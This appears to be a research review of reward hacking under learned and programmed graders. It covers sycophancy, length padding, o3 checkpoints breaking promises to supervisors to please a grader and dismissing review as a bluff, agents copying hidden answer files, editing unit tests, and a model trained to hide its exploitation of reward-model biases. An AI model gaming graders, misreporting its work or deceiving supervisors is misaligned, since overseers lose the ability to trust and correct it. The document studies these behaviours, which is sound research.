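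Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced this to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. On a dataset of conversations, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

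Newer reward models do not always make answers longer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training a base model against a reward model on different kinds of prompts. The model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 668 tokens before training, 729 after training on chat prompts and 400 after training on mathematics prompts. The paper describes answers as growing longer the more open-ended the training prompts were, but only the model trained purely on chat prompts gave longer answers than the base model.

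### MiniMax-M1: a length bias that appeared during training

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, encountered the length bias while training M1, a reasoning model that could write up to 40,000 tokens, and later 80,000. For open-ended tasks, a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its verdict) compared each output with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), this reward model favored longer outputs over shorter ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

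MiniMax first tried to remove the reward model's bias before training the policy, by using training data with a wider range of lengths, adding adversarial examples and changing the model's architecture. These fixes often failed once the policy began training against the reward model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, too, tests on a fixed set of answers predicted robustness poorly.

MiniMax then monitored output length throughout training. When outputs grew longer without better results or deeper reasoning, it immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also clipped and normalized rewards so that superficial features could not produce extreme scores.

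*MiniMax-M1* gives no measurements of the bias or of how well recalibration worked. It also describes the reward model as assessing "CoT responses" (chain-of-thought responses), so it is unclear whether the reward model read the reasoning trace. If it did, M1 could have earned a higher reward by padding its trace, which a policy without a trace cannot do. If it read only the answers, M1 was using the same exploit as older policies that had no reasoning trace.

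### Longer traces when only the answer earns a reward

Outputs grew rapidly longer when NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a model that reasons before answering. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) attributes most of this growth to the reasoning traces, even though the reward came from a reasoning judge that compared only final answers.

NVIDIA says this differs from reward hacking, and compares it to the way a model such as DeepSeek's learns to think longer to earn better rewards. The judge could not have rewarded a long trace directly, but if longer thinking led to higher scores, the policy could have used it either to improve its answers or to fit them to the judge's errors. Comparing gold ratings of answers written after short and long traces would help show which it did.

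NVIDIA considered much of the extra thinking redundant, since ordinary chat requests seldom need extensive reasoning. It added a reward for shorter traces. For each of the 16 outputs in a group, it calculated

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

NVIDIA then subtracted the group's average w from each output's w, multiplied the difference by 0.5 and added it to the judge's score, which ran from about 1 to 5. With three traces of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, for example, w would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and the adjustments would be +0.25, 0 and −0.25. NVIDIA applied the same formula to answer lengths. The outputs with the shortest trace and the shortest answer could each earn a further 0.5 points, but only if their scores were near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

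A later NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, can answer with or without thinking. NVIDIA trained it on every prompt in both modes, with two non-thinking samples for each thinking one. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that both the thinking traces and the final answers became considerably longer. NVIDIA responded by strengthening the length penalties. On tasks without a learned judge, it also began training on outputs that hit the length limit, which it had previously excluded. Alternating between tighter and looser controls improved accuracy while keeping the outputs relatively short.

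Among commercial developers' runs, this one is the closest to a paired comparison, but NVIDIA does not report answer lengths separately with and without thinking. Bhaskar and colleagues did, and found that answers lengthened almost equally in both modes.

### A thinking policy that became more concise

In a third project, NVIDIA trained thinking models of 8 and 14 billion parameters for about 800 steps without a KL penalty, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gave a single score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that this training reduced repetition and verbosity and shortened reasoning traces on simple questions. Scores improved on nearly every benchmark, including mathematics and programming.

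NVIDIA credits the reward model's size. Smaller versions, starting at 7 billion parameters, scored answers more on style than on overall quality. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize. But DeepSeek's policy exploited a reward model that shared R1's architecture, so using a very large reward model does not by itself prevent exploitation.

NVIDIA also used only prompts from the reward model's own training data, because other prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from this set. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%.

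The length limit may be a simpler explanation for the shorter traces. Outputs could not exceed 12,000 tokens, and if a trace had not finished by then, the reward model scored the whole unfinished output, usually low. The policy therefore lost reward for thinking too long. Nemotron 3 Nano had a limit of 49,000 tokens, and NVIDIA did not train on outputs that reached it, at least in the stages with checkable answers. The opposite trends in trace length could come from these settings as much as from the reward models.

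In NVIDIA's run, scores fell on IFEval, which tests instruction following using instructions that a program can check. NVIDIA attributes the decline partly to a conflict between what people prefer and what strict instructions require. Bhaskar and colleagues also saw IFEval scores fall, usually more for the thinking policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* does not establish whether thinking contributed to the decline in NVIDIA's run.

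### The GPT-4o update: sycophancy without a reasoning trace

The best-known case of a learned reward encouraging sycophancy is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that answered without extended reasoning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including the reward based on users' ratings and better use of memory and recent data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers.

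Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.20, and three new changes each raise it by 0.08. With any one change, flattery still lowers the score by 0.12, and with any two, by 0.04. With all three, it raises the score by 0.04, and training starts to make flattery more common.

Lambert suspects that the ratings overpowered the main reward because reinforcement learning favors whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI more cautiously calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish results from runs that each left out one change, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

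By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could tell from its monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and gave more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

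The update shows that a policy can learn a harmful exploit at scale without a reasoning trace, but not what a policy that reasons would have learned from the same rewards. In tests on finished models, reasoning usually made sycophancy less common, but those tests didn't involve training on user ratings.

### Goblins: how a rewarded habit spread

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

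The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of goblins. By these figures, they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. The reward for that personality tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

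OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Model outputs containing the words then entered the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and this made later models more likely to use the words. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

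OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

OpenAI's records of goblin mentions include GPT-5.4 Thinking, so at least one thinking model had the habit. OpenAI does not describe that model's reasoning traces or compare how quickly thinking and non-thinking models learned the habit. A model could exploit the reward without planning, simply by using a word that earned a higher reward, much like "absolutely" in Bhaskar and colleagues' test.

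A later model can pick up an exploit from fine-tuning data without training on the original reward. This complicates any comparison based on released models, because finding the same exploit in a thinking and a non-thinking model would not show that both had discovered it.

### Comparing reports without control runs

Comparing the number of these cases for thinking and non-thinking policies would be misleading because the two kinds often receive different training. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on problems with checkable answers and used preference rewards only briefly. A thinking policy may therefore exploit a learned reward less simply because it was trained on one for less time. The cases also differ in model size, training data and safeguards.

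Researchers who test a safeguard sometimes leave thinking models out of the comparison. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for matching the length of a reference. Without the reward, the 8-billion-parameter non-thinking model averaged 149 tokens instead of 97, and its benchmark score rose from 48.6 to 67.0. The researchers call this "verbosity hacking" and treat the higher score as inflated. They trained a thinking model only with the length reward, so it is unknown whether that model would pad its answers without it.

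Developers also choose what to publish, and they can report only what they notice. Users could see the flattery and the goblins. An exploit that makes wrong answers more convincing, like the one Wen and colleagues found, would be much harder to spot. If thinking policies tend to find exploits that are less visible, as Bhaskar and colleagues suggest, developers' reports will undercount them.

Lambert, an outsider to Meta, recounts that the company launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a second-place score on Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for the site's voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model later ranked far lower.

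Recent reports mostly concern rewards that are not learned. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists six cases from 2026 in which models tried to cheat on tasks, all involving tests, benchmarks or their hidden answers. The goblins are the survey's only detailed example of a learned reward for style. This imbalance may mean that developers have become better at training against learned rewards, or that cheating on a test is easier to prove than a gradual decline in answer quality.

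## What reasoning traces show about graders

Thinking could speed up exploitation if it let a policy work out what its grader rewards. Some reasoning models reason about their graders and act on their conclusions, even against the user's instructions. But in nearly all known cases, the model could read the grader's rule or researchers had taught it the rule. There is no comparable evidence of a model deducing the hidden errors of a learned reward model.

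### Teaching o3 what its grader prefers

A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves like one that tries to please the user, because graders mostly reward what users want. To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behavior followed. It used four checkpoints (saved versions) from the reinforcement-learning run that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained only for capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training.

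The researchers instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning each checkpoint on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. Half described a grader that gives higher scores to Python code with, for example, single quotation marks. The other half described OpenAI's leadership as preferring double quotation marks. They fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model had no described behavior to imitate.

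The documents have to describe both parties and give them opposite preferences. In early trials, the documents described one party at a time, and models treated that party's preference as everyone's. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

If R is the share of programs that use single quotes, the grader's pull is

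logit R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − logit R(grader prefers double, leadership single)

where logit p is the log-odds of p. Shares of 70% and 40%, for example, give 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues measured this for three choices of coding style, comparing the grader's influence with that of coding-assistant users, EU law and OpenAI's leadership. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to each of the three was stronger at the last checkpoint than at the first, with a posterior probability of essentially 1. Comparisons that did not include the grader changed much less. On exercises from a public coding benchmark, however, the probability of any increase was only 60% to 81%, and on a test built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's influence relative to users probably fell.

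In another test, this one of honesty, the model needed a tool to finish a coding task but could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, depending on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference. The last column applies the same log-odds formula to these rates.

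| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, so that information changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the difference. One trace from the late checkpoint includes the fact that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, followed by the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and the model then broke the promise. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

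### Is the increase due to longer reasoning?

Later checkpoints write longer traces, which gives them more chances to recall what the documents taught them. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared traces of similar length, and the grader still had more influence at the late checkpoint. In ten of the tests, the share of the longest traces that mentioned the planted preferences rose from about 1% to 11% over the run. In the other four, nearly all such mentions concerned the grader rather than the other parties. Training seems to have changed what the model reasons about as well as how much it reasons.

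This comparison does not show that thinking is necessary, because every checkpoint reasoned before it answered and nobody ran the same tests with thinking off. A model could learn to favor single quotes from the documents and use them without considering the grader.

A simpler version of the experiment gave a different result. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both the early and late checkpoints favored the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more. On tests designed to provoke such behavior, the share of transcripts that explicitly mentioned satisfying a grader also stayed level, at 30% to 32%. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often treats prompts as possible tests, which makes its choices harder to interpret. That is plausible, and the late checkpoint is also generally worse at following instructions in prompts. But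 the two measures still disagree, and the researchers trust the one that matches their expectations. All the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

A similar effect appeared in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. On short Python problems that could be solved with either loops or a more compact notation, the grader's average pull was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents concerned only coding style and never mentioned unit tests. Learning to cheat on unit tests therefore seems to have made these models more responsive to arbitrary preferences, the kind a learned reward model is likely to have.

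### Following a hint about reward

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model answers with a single number. It receives an instruction and a hint that an odd number will earn reward, but following the hint violates the instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version, and this held across different wordings of the instructions.

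To test whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint regardless of its label, the experimenters renamed the field that contained it. Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow hints labeled "cost" or "loss", where a high value would be bad. So the model was responding to what the label meant. It also ignored the hint under the label "evaluation", a neutral word that the post groups with the negative terms. The model may be reacting to associations from its training rather than calculating what would raise its score.

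In one version, the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded the hint in its reasoning trace and then followed it. A model that had to answer immediately could hardly have done this, so it is the clearest case of extended reasoning giving a model access to a grader's rule, although the rule was already in the prompt and the model only had to decode it.

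The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that this would be misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning if it violated the instructions. One trace includes the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff. OpenAI has published a similar trace from the same checkpoint in another scenario, with reasoning about whether anyone would notice if the model broke a rule against writing code, and whether there would be a penalty.

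### Exploits with a stated reason

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. The files in each workspace offered shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task description had not mentioned and copied the answers in two steps, whereas doing the task honestly takes about eight. Automatic rules identified exploits from records of the commands each model ran and the files it opened.

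Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman says that models often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving, for instance as a way to save time. A model can justify a shortcut this way without considering how the grader works. The example traces in the paper's appendix are reconstructions, so they give little idea of how many rationales referred to the grader.

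*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. Its judge classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed validity lowered that rate by only 6.2 points.

Thaman did not test any model at several levels of reasoning effort. The nearest comparison is between models from the same developer:

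| Developer | Model, exploit rate | Models trained more heavily for reasoning, exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 0.9% | o1, 6.8%; o3-mini, 7.1%; o4-mini, 8.4%; o3, 11.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 13.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.9% |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because both models have the same architecture and pretraining. But all their later training differs, as Thaman acknowledges, so the gap could come from the reinforcement learning, the thinking R1-Zero learned through it, or DeepSeek-V3's training on examples of good behavior. R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules, not a learned reward model. The Anthropic pair is even weaker evidence about the effect of thinking, because Sonnet 4.5 can also reason at length and is the newer model.

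The breakdown by type of task deserves little weight. Each model attempted 10 instances of each of four types, with six steps per instance, plus 35 longer chains. Even if all the chains belonged to one type, that type would have only 95 runs, so a single exploit would be more than 1% of them. Yet the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on the four types. The overall rates fit the sample sizes better, at roughly 2 exploits in 275 runs for DeepSeek-V3 and 38 in 275 for R1-Zero.

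### Do more capable models exploit more?

In Thaman's results, a model's capability predicts its exploit rate poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks (88.5%) and had no exploits, while o3 completed almost as many (87.9%) and had one of the highest exploit rates. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the published completion and exploit rates is about 0.26, which is too weak to mean much in so small a sample.

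Rogero's survey shows that other studies disagree with one another. A June 2026 report from the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploited more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite. The evaluator METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had tested in the same setup.

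Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. According to Thaman, ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so extra ability can only help a model cheat. In SpecBench, a stronger model can also write a better program. Thaman's own benchmark has a standard and a hard version of each task, with the same shortcuts in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 steps on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard version, with increases from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

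If a learned reward model works the same way, thinking could reduce exploitation while it makes good answers easier to write. Once the answers are about as good as the policy can make them, an exploit may be the only way left to raise the score. None of these studies tests this, because their graders are programs or fixed instructions.

### Rules a model can read and errors it must find

A programmed grader is often a file that the model can open. Højmark and colleagues ran o3 checkpoints on tests designed to tempt models into pursuing reward. In the runs that gave them a command line, the checkpoints looked for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys about a quarter to a third of the time.

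A model that learns to look up its grader can also try to look things up where it has no way to do so. One gpt-oss-120b model had learned to edit unit tests. The researchers taught it which coding style users prefer, then asked it what that style was. In 23 of 96 samples it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to search a code repository or the web, which it couldn't reach from the chat.

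A learned reward model has no grading file for the policy to read, so the policy has only its general knowledge about graders and what it learned from earlier scores during training.

A programmed rule that the model cannot see imitates this situation more closely. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a checker that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The prompt did not mention this rule. The models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so that a trace ending in 115,200 led to the answer −115,200. They evidently found the rule by trial, and they did not state it in their traces.

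In a programming version, the checker also accepted any solution that contained the word "else". The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stopped writing a reasoning trace, which it didn't need in order to add a word. These hidden rules are far simpler than the errors of a real reward model, and planning might help a policy exploit a more complicated error. But the results show that training can teach a thinking policy an exploit that it didn't find by reasoning.

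### A model that knew 52 reward-model biases

Researchers have also tested what happens when a model does know about such errors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents about the supposed biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026), which later analyzed the model, reports that there were 52 of these biases, all invented. Two examples were that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and that they penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

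The model acted on this knowledge. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a public replication, describe the original as trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that models taught such preferences then act on them. A language model can therefore represent a reward model's errors in words and use them in its answers.

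The researchers wrote down these biases and taught them to the model, which did not discover any of them itself. Højmark and colleagues likewise taught o3 about quotation marks. Both experiments therefore test whether a model acts on a scorer's preferences once it knows them, but not whether it can learn those preferences from scores. In OpenAI's goblin case, a learned reward did favor a strange habit, but the company identified the cause by comparing scored outputs rather than by reading the model's account of what earned reward.

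A direct test would be fairly easy to run. After training a policy against a reward model with known biases, researchers could show the policy pairs of answers that differ only in one biased feature and ask which answer the reward model scored higher. If the policy predicted these scores better than it had before training, it would have learned something about the reward model that it could report. Running the test with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning helps the policy retrieve that knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues' policies that learned to write "absolutely" would be good subjects, because the exact size of the bonus for that word is known.

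### What a trace can leave out

Even if the traces from such a run never mentioned the reward, the policy might still have learned something about it. In Thaman's data, 28% of exploits came without a stated rationale. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the traces that preceded the minus signs looked entirely normal, and a 72-billion-parameter model checking the traces for cheating often missed it.

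Wang and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on what the trace contains. They cut the trace off at several points, force the model to answer each time, and record how often the answer earns the reward. A model that relies on a loophole can get the reward almost immediately, whereas one that needs its reasoning rarely gets it until near the end. In one experiment, where the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number, the method scored nearly a perfect 1.0 on an index that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 0.7 for the model that read the traces. The result would be harder to interpret with a learned reward model, because an answer to an easy question can also score highly after little reasoning.

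A model's internal activity can show awareness of a grader that its trace does not mention. Højmark and colleagues describe two findings Anthropic has published about its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader although neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned. The second finding is the most direct evidence that thinking about a grader helps a model score well, but it does not distinguish inspectable graders from learned ones or show that the model needs a written trace.

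Traces that mention the grader can also mislead. The late o3 checkpoint's traces often contain several theories of what a test was for, which makes it hard to tell which of them, if any, determined the answer. One trace includes the observation that the grader favored double quotes and speculation that the test might measure loyalty to OpenAI's leadership. The model then submitted code with single quotes.
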